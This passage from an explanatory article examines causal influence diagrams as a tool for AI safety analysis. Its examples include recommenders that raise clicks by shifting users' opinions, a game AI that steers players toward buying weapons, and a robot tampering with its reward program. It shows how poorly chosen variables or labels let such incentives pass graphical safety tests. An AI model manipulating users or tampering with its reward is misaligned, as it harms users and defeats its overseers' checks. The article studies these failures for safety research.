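For the recommender, the important rule is the one that produces predicted clicks. Suppose the developers train the predictor on records of what users did after seeing each kind of post. With the numbers from the previous section, it predicts 0.68 clicks for an extreme post and 0.5 for a neutral one, so the recommender shows extreme posts. If users changed so that neutral posts shifted their opinions and extreme posts did not, retraining the predictor on new records would reverse the predictions, and a retrained recommender would show neutral posts. The way posts influence opinions therefore affects the predictor's rule, which in turn affects the recommender's policy.

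On the other reading, the developers follow the advice of Everitt and colleagues and train the predictor to ignore changes in opinion, so the recommender's policy does not depend on how posts influence opinions.

Both readings fit the same six arrows, because a predictor that has finished training takes no input from the user's later opinions. The test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on both readings. The theorem is correct, but on the first reading a developer would be wrong to conclude that the recommender would not manipulate users. The recommender chooses posts that shift opinions because such posts earned clicks in the past. Kenton and colleagues regard this as influencing the user in a goal-directed way, since the recommender adapts to how its posts affect people.

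They write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on several papers that apply it. They argue that if one graph supports opposite conclusions, nobody can safely draw a conclusion from the graph alone. They propose that an analyst can trust the analysis only if no mechanism has an incoming arrow, except those behind the agent's decisions. This means the rules that govern the rest of the system must not depend on one another.

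Kenton and colleagues think this condition is often reasonable, because researchers on causality often assume that mechanisms are independent. Their standard example is that altitude affects temperature in the same way in every country, even though countries differ in altitude. But Kenton and colleagues note that the assumption fails where agents help to produce the data, which they expect to be the case for much sociological data and for data from AI systems in training. They say it is common to build a user model from past clicks, so the condition may fail for many ordinary recommenders.

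This is probably the best evidence for the critics, because people who knew the method well drew a diagram that omitted the assumption on which the system's safety depended. It is also some evidence for the defenders, because researchers in the same tradition found the ambiguity by using a more detailed graph, and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. The more detailed graph still depends on the modeller's knowledge, however, because the modeller has to know how the developers trained the predictor before drawing the arrow from the rule for opinions to the rule for predicted clicks. With the condition, the modeller at least knows to check whether each learned component's training data would have been different if people had reacted differently to the system.

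### Evidence from designs and experiments

Developers can check some arrows against their code, but the recommender example shows that the finished system's code is not enough. The code that computes predicted clicks would match the original diagram exactly, so a developer would also need to examine how the predictor's training data was generated.

Experimenters can find arrows that the design does not settle. In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, an experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. In Carey's first pair of models, the experimenter would hold D at 0 and change W from 0 to 1. Utility would rise in model A and stay at 0 in model B, so the experimenter would draw an arrow from W to U only for model A. The same procedure finds arrows between mechanisms, and another algorithm uses the results to label decisions and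 utilities.

The number of combinations the simple procedure has to test grows quickly as variables are added. With five variables that each take two values, an experimenter may need to test 5 × 2⁴ = 80 combinations of settings. With 20 such variables, the number is 20 × 2¹⁹, or over 10 million. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually require more assumptions.

It can also be hard to make the necessary changes. A company can test whether posts affect opinions by assigning posts to users at random and surveying them afterwards, but it cannot set a user's opinions directly to see whether they affect clicks. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use only variables that they know how to measure and change, and to apply the same standard to mechanisms. By that standard, a company would need some way of changing how people form opinions. Without one, it would have to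 rely on a natural change or a thought experiment.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested how much a correct graph helps a model learn to predict an environment with several agents. With matched data and full observation, models with the graph did no better in unfamiliar conditions than models without it. The graph limited errors when the models could observe only part of the environment, and it helped when the layout changed. But learning reliable causal structure from low-level sensors with few interventions was intractable in practice. A correct graph was therefore most useful in conditions where it would also be hard to learn from data.

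### Learning the arrows from an agent

A modeller could also obtain the arrows from a capable AI system. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a method for recovering an agent's causal model by watching how its choices change. The method comes from the proof of the paper's theorem, mentioned in the previous section, that highly adaptable agents must have learned such a model.

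The sprinkler example from the first section shows how this works. Suppose an agent predicts whether the grass is healthy and earns 1 if it is right. An investigator tells it that the sprinkler will be on with probability q, and that otherwise someone will replace the lawn with dead grass. If turning on the sprinkler makes the grass healthy with probability 0.9, the expected utilities are:

predict healthy: 0.9q

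predict unhealthy: 0.1q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q

These are equal when q = 5/9, so an optimal agent switches its prediction at that point. The investigator can calculate the figure of 0.9 from the switching point, without seeing a lawn. A similar test, which mixes turning the sprinkler off with a chance of healthy turf, shows that the grass is healthy with probability only 0.1 when the sprinkler is off. Together the two tests show that the sprinkler affects the grass. If the arrow ran from grass to sprinkler instead, turning on the sprinkler would leave the probability of healthy grass at 0.5, and the agent would predict unhealthy grass for every q below 1. The investigator can therefore work out the arrow's direction from the agent's choices, but not from the original table of frequencies.

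Richens and Everitt prove that, for optimal agents, this method recovers the whole graph of variables upstream of utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of utility but not its average. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also recovered models in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

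Richens and Everitt present the result as an answer to people who doubt that anyone can obtain the causal models that safety methods require. A sufficiently capable agent already has such a model, and in principle an investigator can extract it. But the investigator must already have a list of variables, know the agent's utility function and observe the agent's policy under changes to every variable. The result therefore helps determine the arrows only after someone has made the other modelling choices.

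A more serious limitation for incentive analysis is that the theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect utility through the environment, as when a prediction about grass has no effect on the grass. They do not cover a recommender that gains clicks by changing opinions. No task they cover can have an instrumental control incentive on a chance variable, because such an incentive requires a path from the decision through that variable to utility. Richens and Everitt adopted the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expected that others could remove it.

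In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) reports that he and Karthika Mohan have since extended the framework to tasks where decisions act through the environment, and examined sequences of decisions. This removes the main theoretical obstacle to applying the approach to manipulation. Ceriscioli still lists practical algorithms as future work, along with a better account of which assumptions let an investigator recover which parts of a model.

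Not every agent needs the relevant knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals, and suggests that developers could use the models recovered from these agents to debug their behaviour. It also shows that an optimal agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its action need not learn how the environment will change afterwards. A recommender whose only goal is the next click might therefore change users' opinions without containing any model of how it does so.

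Carey has reservations about relying on Richens and Everitt's theorem, because real systems cannot respond well to every possible change and so need not have a complete causal model. Even when a system has that causal knowledge, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights and be hard to extract. Carey recommends testing whether leading systems contain causal models, as researchers have done with board games. Richens and Everitt describe one such test, in which a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello had learned an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

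Carey's other reservation is that the theorem covers only what would happen after an intervention. Measuring the strength of an instrumental control incentive requires comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same individual under a different decision. Two models can make the same predictions about every intervention and still differ on this comparison. In an example adapted from Carey's thesis, the first model has 90% of lawns healthy only with the sprinkler on and 10% healthy only with it off. In the second, 80% need the sprinkler, 10% are healthy either way and 10% are unhealthy either way. In both, 90% of lawns are healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. But if a lawn is healthy with the sprinkler on, the chance that it would have been healthy without it is zero in the first model and one in nine in the second. No experiment can distinguish the models, because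 nobody can both water a lawn and leave it dry. An analyst who only wants to rule out an incentive avoids this problem, because the arrows are enough for that.

An imperfect agent may also have false beliefs about its environment. Ceriscioli proposes studying these beliefs directly, for example to learn which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate. The agent's beliefs could be more useful than the true arrows for predicting what it will try to do, though the true arrows determine what its actions will cause. But an investigator can recover beliefs only from an existing agent, so developers who want to compare designs before training would still have to get their arrows from design documents, experiments or earlier systems.

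## How the choice of variables and level of detail fixes the answer

Every method in the previous section for finding arrows starts from a list of variables. Leaving a variable off the list can hide the route by which an AI system manipulates people. Combining two variables into one can make a safe design look dangerous, or the reverse.

### A variable missing from a redesign

Armstrong and Gorman's critique of the recommender redesign depends on a missing variable. In their example, an AI system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and tries to get them to buy weapons. It can do this by matching a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon, a method for which they cite a patent. The new player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference and buys it.

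In their diagram, the decision is the choice of opponent and the utility is the player's spending. R0 is the player's original ranking of the weapons, and R is the ranking after the match. To stop the AI from manipulating R, the developers use the same remedy as for the recommender. They reward the AI for the spending it predicts assuming the player's ranking is still R0. The diagram then no longer admits an instrumental control incentive on R.

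The remedy sometimes works. Suppose a longsword costs $5 and a flashier sword costs $20 (the prices are invented), and the player knows at first that they are equally good. A player who loses to an opponent with the flashy sword overrates it and pays $20 for one. Either opponent teaches the player the same things about fighting with swords. When the AI assumes the player still rates the swords equally, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper one after either match, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

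Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to use one. This gameplay knowledge, K, was not in the diagram, and it now changes whenever R does. An AI that has watched thousands of matches has seen only the first two rows of this table:

| Opponent's weapon | Gameplay knowledge K | Ranking R | Observed? | Player spends | Prediction based on R | Prediction based on K |
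|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword skills | original | yes | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | mace skills | mace on top | yes | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | mace skills | original | no | unknown | $5 | $20 |

One predictor has learned that players buy the weapon they rank highest, and the other that they buy the weapon they know how to use. Both fit all the data. The redesigned AI assumes the original ranking after either match, so it has to compare the first row with the third. If its predictions are based on R, it predicts $5 either way and has no reason to prefer the mace. If they are based on K, it predicts $20 from the mace and behaves as it did before the redesign.

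A predictor could also use both variables. Let r be 1 if the ranking has changed and 0 if not, let k be 1 if the player has learned to use a mace and 0 if not, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1:

predicted spending = 5 + 15 × (w·r + (1 − w)·k)

Every value of w fits the first two rows. In the third row, r is 0 and k is 1, so the prediction is 20 − 15w. This equals $5 only if w is 1. Even a predictor that gives R a weight of 0.9 predicts $6.50 from the mace, and the AI will choose it.

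The graphical test is still correct about R, since changing R does not affect the reward under any of these predictors. A diagram that included K would admit an incentive on K, and the change in rankings would be a side effect. Armstrong considers this more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the AI can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the rankings. The original diagram does not show K as a separate variable but includes its effect in the arrow from the choice of opponent to predicted spending, so nothing in the diagram prompts a developer to ask about K.

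More data would be of limited help. Some players will learn to use the mace without changing their rankings, but they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. If the third row contains only such players, the AI will use their buying habits to choose opponents for everyone. Developers could get better evidence by teaching mace skills to randomly chosen players in a tutorial that didn't affect their rankings, but they would have to think of K before they knew they needed this experiment.

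### Holtman's redrawing

Holtman replies that Armstrong and Gorman drew the example strangely. When they added K, they removed the direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending, which implies that the opponent affects spending only through rankings and knowledge. Holtman points out that an opponent could also steal everything the player owns, forcing the player to buy replacements. He restores the arrow and adds another from K to R. He then extends the remedy so that the AI assumes the player's original knowledge as well as the original ranking.

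This deals with the incentive on K in the diagram, but the AI still has to predict what players would spend after facing a mace if neither their knowledge nor their ranking had changed, which it has never observed. With the restored arrow, a predictor can also fit all the data by learning only that players who face a mace spend $20, and then the extended remedy does nothing. The restored arrow even causes trouble in the case with two swords, where the original remedy seemed to work, because a predictor can attribute the extra spending to the choice of opponent instead of to R.

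Holtman accepts that developers could keep separating variables from the direct arrow and treating each the same way. Each step would make the AI worse at raising spending. He suggests that choosing opponents at random would be simpler in practice. That would remove the incentive, but also the AI's usefulness to the company.

The direction of Holtman's new arrow matters too. If it runs from knowledge (K) to rankings (R), R still has no path to the redesigned reward. But players may also practise with the weapon they rank highest, so that an arrow runs from R to K. If the AI still uses the player's new knowledge in its predictions, a path then runs from the choice of opponent through R and K to predicted spending, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on R.

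Another participant in the discussion wondered whether the problem would disappear if the opponent also affected spending through a path without a node. Holtman answered that a modeller can always replace a node on a path with a single arrow, or the reverse, and get equivalent predictions. He is right that drawing K as a node does not change the game. But the remedy replaces the value of one node and leaves everything else as it is, so developers who draw different nodes will build different systems. If the developers had treated knowledge and rankings as a single variable, "what the player thinks about weapons", the same remedy would have reset both.

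### Omitting and merging variables

Holtman's claim about paths is true of most chance nodes. If a modeller deletes one and draws an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children, any remaining variables that were linked by a directed path still are, so the test for instrumental control gives the same results for them. For example, a modeller could delete influenced opinions from the diagram of the recommender rewarded for actual clicks. The posts would still affect clicks, but nobody could use the diagram to ask about opinions, and someone who saw only this version would find nothing troubling in it.

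Common causes are an exception and have to stay in the diagram. In the recommender diagram, the user's original opinions affect both the model of those opinions and the influenced opinions. Without the original opinions, the model would be connected to the user's later behaviour only through the posts, and the test for value of information would wrongly imply that the recommender gains nothing from consulting the model. The same restriction applied when Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, drew reward modelling, in which an AI system learns its reward from human feedback. They left out the learned reward model for simplicity, but they had to keep the human's preferences because they cause the correlation between separate pieces of feedback.

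Observations are another exception. The calorie recommender in the first section receives the user's step count but not their activity. Deleting the step count and linking activity directly to the decision would give the system exact information about something it can only estimate. The shorter diagram could not show that the system would gain from a better fitness tracker.

Merging two variables is riskier than omitting one. Suppose a modeller merges original and influenced opinions into one variable, "user opinions", in the diagram of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. Posts affect user opinions, user opinions affect the model, and the model affects predicted clicks, so the merged diagram admits the incentive that the redesign removed. The arrows also form a loop, because the recommender uses the model to choose posts. Loops are not allowed, so the modeller would have to delete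 the information link or separate the opinions again. The rule against loops therefore rules out some bad merges, but not all.

Merging two variables can make a diagram show an instrumental control incentive that neither variable has, but it can't hide one that either has, as long as the merged variable records the values of both and the diagram has no loops. Any path that runs from the decision through one of the variables to utility also runs through the merged variable, so if the merged diagram has no such path, neither variable can have the incentive. If it has one, the incentive may apply to one variable, both or neither.

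The other tests do not have this safe direction, because they depend on what the agent observes. In the grade example, the university removes high school from its model's inputs, and the model observes gender but not race. If race and gender are separate variables, the diagram admits no response incentive on either. If the modeller merges them into "demographics" and marks this as observed, the diagram gives the model access to race, which does help to predict grades. The diagram then admits a response incentive on demographics, so removing high school appears to have failed even though it worked.

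Merging variables can also hide an incentive. Suppose the calorie recommender could buy data from a heart-rate monitor. Heart rate reflects activity, so it has possible value of information for a system that sees only step counts. If the modeller merges step count and activity into an observed variable called "exercise", the diagram implies that the system already knows the user's activity, and the test rules out any value in the heart-rate data. A developer using this test to predict which personal data the system would benefit from collecting would wrongly exclude heart rate.

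### Variables that summarise too much

Unlike the merged variables above, most summaries discard information. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use an invented example about total cholesterol to show what can go wrong. In the example, LDL cholesterol tends to cause heart disease and HDL cholesterol tends to prevent it. Each can be high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

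| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

The average risk in this population is about 0.48. A doctor who brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium might reduce the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. They warn that a randomised trial of one treatment would give a single figure, and the results would not show how much that figure depended on the treatment.

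They then change the numbers so that the risk depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Bringing the total to medium now gives a risk of 0.3 however the doctor does it. The effect of total cholesterol on another disease in the example remains ambiguous, because that disease has a probability of 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. Whether a modeller can safely use a summary variable therefore depends on which effect they are studying.

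An ambiguous variable can make a manipulative system pass the test for instrumental control. Suppose a recommender can show a post that always changes a user's political opinions or one that always changes their taste in food. Users click with probability 0.8 if their politics have changed and 0.5 otherwise. The recommender shows the political post, and it has an instrumental control incentive on political opinions because its expected utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 if those opinions stayed the same.

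Now suppose the company's diagram contains only the number of opinions that changed. That number is 1 after either post, so no arrow runs from posts to it, and the test correctly rules out an instrumental control incentive on it. The effect through politics becomes part of the direct arrow from posts to clicks. The company could truthfully report that its recommender has no incentive to control how many opinions it changes, even though the recommender raises its click rate by changing people's politics.

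The online article *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* explains a test for this problem that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017, which compares a detailed model with a summary of it. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the summary. Every intervention in the summary must also correspond to one that somebody could make in the detailed model. Total cholesterol fails the test in the first version of the example, because two detailed interventions that both produce a medium total lead to different risks. The number of changed opinions fails for the same reason.

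The test doesn't settle which variables are suitable, because the detailed model it relies on needs suitable variables too. The article suggests stopping at a model that people already trust, such as one of physics or of the computation itself. For an AI system, the computation is available in principle. But the article criticises the method in *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, for starting with convenient variables such as an action or a reward, when the full record of a training run is a vast graph of individual calculations. Before an experimenter can intervene on one of these convenient variables, somebody has to decide which weights to change and how. For users' opinions, there is no trusted detailed model.

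### Comparing whole frameworks

The level of detail matters most when developers use diagrams to compare designs. In the same 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of about a dozen frameworks for training or deploying advanced AI, most of them safety proposals. They started with a standard reinforcement learning system, in which actions change the state of the world and the state determines the reward.

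A modeller can draw the state as one node or several. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a program that scores pictures of the floor. If a single node represents both the floor and the program, the diagram admits an incentive to control the state, which could mean cleaning the floor or tampering with the program. If the floor and the program have separate nodes, the diagram admits an incentive to control each. Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy in which the robot predicts the results of its plans and scores them with the original program, so later changes to the program don't affect the reward. The diagram with separate nodes shows that this removes the incentive to tamper, but the diagram with one node is the same before and after the remedy.

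Some of the comparisons are informative because the diagrams divide the systems in similar ways. For example, the diagrams for reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) both extend the one for standard reinforcement learning. In CIRL, an AI system and a human pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, and the system has to infer it from the human's actions. The CIRL diagram has an arrow directly from the human's preferences to the reward, while in reward modelling the preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. Corrupting the feedback in reward modelling therefore changes the reward even if the human's preferences stay the same, which is a possible weakness that CIRL, as drawn, does not have.

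When the paper appeared, a commenter in an online discussion objected that each box in such a diagram stands for a complicated function, and that the boxes usually contain far more information than the connections between them. The commenter added that people can divide an algorithm into boxes in different ways, so two diagrams may not be comparable, such as those for CIRL and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, a human combines a weaker system's answers to simpler questions into an answer to a hard one, and a system learns to answer hard questions by training on such answers. The commenter concluded that if readers have to consult the text to understand a diagram, the text may be the better explanation.

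A causal influence diagram clearly contains far less information than the system it models. Once a modeller has put the recommender's five variables in order, there are ten possible arrows, so the diagram records ten yes-or-no choices. A click predictor may have millions of weights. The soundness theorems hold whatever the boxes contain, but developers often need to know more than the diagram shows. The two predictors in the game example differ only in the contents of one box, and that difference determines whether the AI pushes maces on new players.

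Everitt replied that the modeller does have to choose how much to put in each node, and that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining. He attributed the mismatch to the frameworks themselves, since CIRL specifies little more than that the system will somehow infer human preferences from human actions, while IDA includes a fairly detailed training procedure. He added that drawing the diagrams makes people notice this difference.

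Noticing that CIRL leaves out its training procedure is useful, and a reader of two separate papers might miss it, but it does not make the two diagrams comparable. An incentive that appears in the IDA diagram but not in the CIRL diagram might be absent from CIRL, or might belong to a part that nobody has specified yet. Comparing them would require filling in CIRL's training procedure, and different ways of doing so could give different answers. Kenton and colleagues describe another case, an actor-critic system, in which a coarse diagram shows an incentive that a more detailed but mistaken one misses.

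### Rules for choosing variables

Philosophers of causation have the same difficulty. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) discuss actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. They describe the choice of variables as partly subjective, but hold that once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model with variables only for the two throws and whether the bottle breaks treats Suzy and Billy alike, so it counts both throws as causes. If the modeller adds variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

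Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding variables changes such verdicts only if it creates a new path. They propose that a modeller could defend a model by showing that further variables no longer change its verdict. Applied to incentives, this test would catch some mistakes, such as a missing route from rankings through knowledge to predicted spending. It would not have caught the original problem in the game, which was that the developers needed to ask about K rather than R. If K lies only on the route from the choice of opponent to spending, adding K and any number of similar variables leaves the verdict on R unchanged. This supports the critics, because somebody has to think of the important variable before the test can be applied to it.

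A modeller also has to choose the values a variable can take. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push, but any push sets off the burglar alarm. A variable for whether he pushed hard is enough to explain whether the door opens, but explaining the alarm requires a third value for a gentle push. Similarly, a variable for whether a user's opinions became extreme could not represent a recommender's gain from small shifts in those opinions.

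Another of their rules is that the values of different variables must not be logically related. A model should not have one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says it loudly, because nobody could set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". In the game example, if R means the player's view of which weapon would be most useful in his or her own hands, it partly includes K. No experiment could then change one and hold the other fixed, so the developers would need to redefine their variables. If R means the player's view of the weapons' general quality, the two are logically separate, and the tutorial experiment could in principle distinguish their effects.

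These rules narrow the choice of variables but don't settle it. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the philosopher Jim Woodward's account, the leading account of causal explanation in terms of interventions, does not effectively constrain which variables to use. Woodward has defended several criteria, including a preference for variables that people can manipulate. He argues that once researchers have fixed a broad goal, such as causal explanation, the system under study determines which variables serve it. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* similarly treats total cholesterol as an unsuitable choice of cause in a study like the one above. In incentive analysis, the goal is usually to learn whether a system will influence something that people care about. A company that measures only clicks and a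 user who worries about manipulation could therefore choose different variables and both apply the criteria correctly.

Data can sometimes reveal a bad choice of variables. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) show that ill-defined variables can mislead standard methods of finding arrows from data. They propose detecting such variables by separating the data into statistically independent components. This method could help a modeller notice that a summary such as total cholesterol combines things with different effects.

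Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and tries to derive the variables. In a talk, he praises Pearl's approach to causality but calls it "cheating" because it takes the variables as given, which hides much of the work. He instead starts with a set of possible states of the world and considers the ways of factorising it. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* explains that a factorisation describes the set as a product of separate factors, so that each combination of their values corresponds to exactly one state.

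The hallway lamp from the second section, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, shows how this might help. The hallway has four possible states, and any two of the first switch, the second switch and the lamp are enough to identify the state. There are therefore three ways to describe the hallway with two two-valued factors. Suppose the first switch is up 30% of the time and the second, independently, 40% of the time. The lamp is then on 60% of the time when the first switch is up and 40% of the time when it is down, so the lamp and the first switch are not independent. The lamp and the second switch are not independent either. Only the description using both switches has independent factors, so the data alone are enough to identify it. If each switch is instead up half the time, still independently, all three pairs are independent and the data are not enough to choose between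 them.

This method reduces how much the modeller has to assume, but somebody still has to list the possible states. If a games company's records do not distinguish players who have learned to use a mace from those who have not, no factorisation of the recorded states will include gameplay knowledge.

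## How the choice of agent and objective fixes the answer

After choosing the variables and arrows, a modeller must still label which nodes are decisions, which are utilities, and which decisions belong to the same agent. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, privately questioned the method because a reasonable-looking choice of labels can make the test for instrumental control give a false answer. Kenton and colleagues later reported his objection.

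### Actor-critic learning

The objection concerns a common design for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One part of the system, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each possible action would bring. The critic learns by comparing its estimates with the rewards that follow, and the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highest.

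Kenton and colleagues model one round of this with six variables:

- Q: the critic's scores, one for each possible action
- A: the actor's action
- S: the state that results from the action
- R: the reward, which depends on the state
- Y = Q(A): the score of the action the actor chose
- W = −(R − Y)²: the accuracy of that score, which is 0 if the score equals the reward and negative otherwise

The actor's objective is Y and the critic's is W. The arrows are A → S → R → W, Q → Y, A → Y and Y → W. The model has no arrow from Q to A because the actor adjusts to the critic's scores over many rounds and does not consult them within a round.

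Suppose the recommender rewarded for actual clicks works this way. Its actions are posts, the state is the user's opinions and the reward is 1 for a click. With the earlier numbers, an extreme post brings 0.68 expected clicks and a neutral one 0.5. A well-trained critic scores the posts accordingly, and the actor learns to show extreme ones. If users with shifted opinions clicked with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, an extreme post would bring only 0.38 expected clicks. The critic would lower the score of extreme posts, and the actor would switch to neutral ones. In the ordinary sense of the words, the system as a whole is trying to influence opinions and clicks.

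### Three diagrams of one system

A modeller could easily treat the critic as the only agent, because the critic does the evaluating and the actor, which just does whatever scores highest, looks more like a mechanism than a decision-maker. A then becomes a chance node. The only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility is Q → Y → W, which does not pass through S or R. The test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions or clicks, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence either.

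| | Critic as the only agent | Actor and critic as two agents | One agent, less detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, the critic's scores | decision | critic's decision | left out |
| A, the action | chance | actor's decision | decision |
| S, the state | chance | chance | chance |
| R, the reward | chance | chance | utility |
| Y, the score of the chosen action | chance | actor's utility | left out |
| W, the accuracy of the score | utility | critic's utility | left out |
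| Incentive to control S and R | ruled out | single-agent test does not apply | possible |

Kenton and colleagues reject the first diagram and accept the other two. The first and second have the same variables and arrows, and differ only in the labels on A and Y.

Correcting those labels still does not produce the right answer. The single-agent test, applied to each agent in turn, would find no incentive on S or R for either, because the actor's only path to its utility is A → Y. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the actor nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward. The test goes wrong because it treats the other agent's policy as fixed. If the critic's scores were fixed, the actor would keep showing extreme posts however users reacted, since it adapts to users only because the critic does.

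Other definitions have the same difficulty when there are several agents. Extra information can never hurt a single agent that chooses optimally, since the agent can ignore it. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows about the extra information may play more cautiously and leave the agent worse off. They leave general definitions for several agents to future work. Kenton and colleagues add that a useful definition would have to capture the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly.

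The least detailed diagram, A → S → R, admits an incentive on both the state and the reward. It is accurate only while the critic's scores are accurate. Just after users change, those scores are out of date, so the actor still shows extreme posts, which now bring 0.38 clicks instead of 0.5. A modeller who used this diagram would predict neutral posts.

Adding an arrow from Q to A in the first diagram would create the path Q → A → S → R → W. The diagram would then admit an incentive on opinions and clicks, but for the wrong reason, because the critic's utility is accuracy. When a click has probability p, the critic's lowest possible expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a neutral post and about 0.236 for an extreme post with a click probability of 0.38. A critic that could steer the actor would gain by underrating neutral posts, because clicks on extreme ones are slightly easier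 to predict. The diagram would therefore predict a system that gives up clicks to make them more predictable.

The actor-critic example also explains why the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is an ambiguous case. If the developers train its predictor on users' past reactions, the predictor is a critic and the recommender is an actor. The diagram of that system left out actual clicks and the accuracy of the predictions, so it included the actor's objective but not the critic's. The recommender passed the test even though the predictor's outputs would steer it towards posts that get more clicks by changing users' opinions.

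### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose that modellers find the labels by experiment. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Their procedure uses the mechanised graph introduced earlier, with a node for the rule behind each variable, and works roughly as follows:

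1. Change the rule behind one variable, holding all the others fixed except one, and record whether that one adapts.
2. If it does, stop the first variable from affecting any others and repeat the change. If the second rule still adapts, the first variable matters for its own sake.
3. Stop the second variable from affecting any others and repeat the change. If its rule no longer adapts, it was adapting because of its consequences.
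4. If a pair passes both checks, label the first variable a utility and the second a decision. Decisions and utilities that such pairs link together belong to one agent. Every other variable is a chance node.

The mouse on the icy floor, for instance, adapts to both the ice and where the cheese usually is. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The mouse's position is therefore a chance node, and getting the cheese is the utility.

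In the actor-critic recommender, the experiments would give these results:

| Rule the experimenter changes | Rule that adapts | Does it still adapt when the changed variable affects nothing else? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How posts affect opinions (S) | critic's | no | chance |
| How opinions affect clicks (R) | critic's | no | chance |
| How the critic's scores determine the actor's payoff (Y) | actor's and critic's | actor's yes, critic's no | actor's utility |
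| How the system measures accuracy (W) | critic's | yes | critic's utility |

For example, if the experimenter reversed Y so that low scores gave the highest value of Y, the actor would learn to choose the action with the lowest score, even if Y no longer affected W. This makes A a decision and Y its utility. Q and W form a second pair, which is not linked to the first, so the procedure finds two agents. This result refutes the diagram in which the critic is the only agent, without relying on anyone's intuition about whether an actor is a mechanism.

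Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each separate group of linked decisions and utilities is one agent, with at least one of each.
- After any change to the rules, every agent responds optimally.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have rules that adapt because of their consequences.
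- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The assumption of optimal responses is hard for trained systems to meet. The experimenter would have to retrain the recommender after every change, and an actor that failed to learn that neutral posts had become better would look like a chance node. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions whose rules visibly respond to the changes, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

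### Two cases where the procedure fails

The procedure cannot separate agents that share a utility. Kenton and colleagues show that in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a human and a robot pursue the same reward, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A safety researcher might want to know whether the robot would benefit from influencing the human's later choices, but the resulting diagram treats those choices as the robot's own. They suggest that differences in what the human and the robot each remember might help to tell them apart.

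The procedure also fails when an agent's decision affects its utility only through another agent's policy. Suppose a video platform decides how much to pay for extreme videos, and creators choose what to make before they learn the payment. The payment affects the creators' income, and the videos affect the platform's revenue. Within one round, no path leads from the payment to the platform's revenue. Over many rounds, creators learn what the platform usually pays, so the platform could raise its revenue by changing its payment rule. The proof assumes that agents do not exploit this route, and the procedure labels both the platform's payment and its revenue as chance nodes, so the diagram attributes no incentives to the platform. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to gain utility this way.

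### Labels depend on the variables

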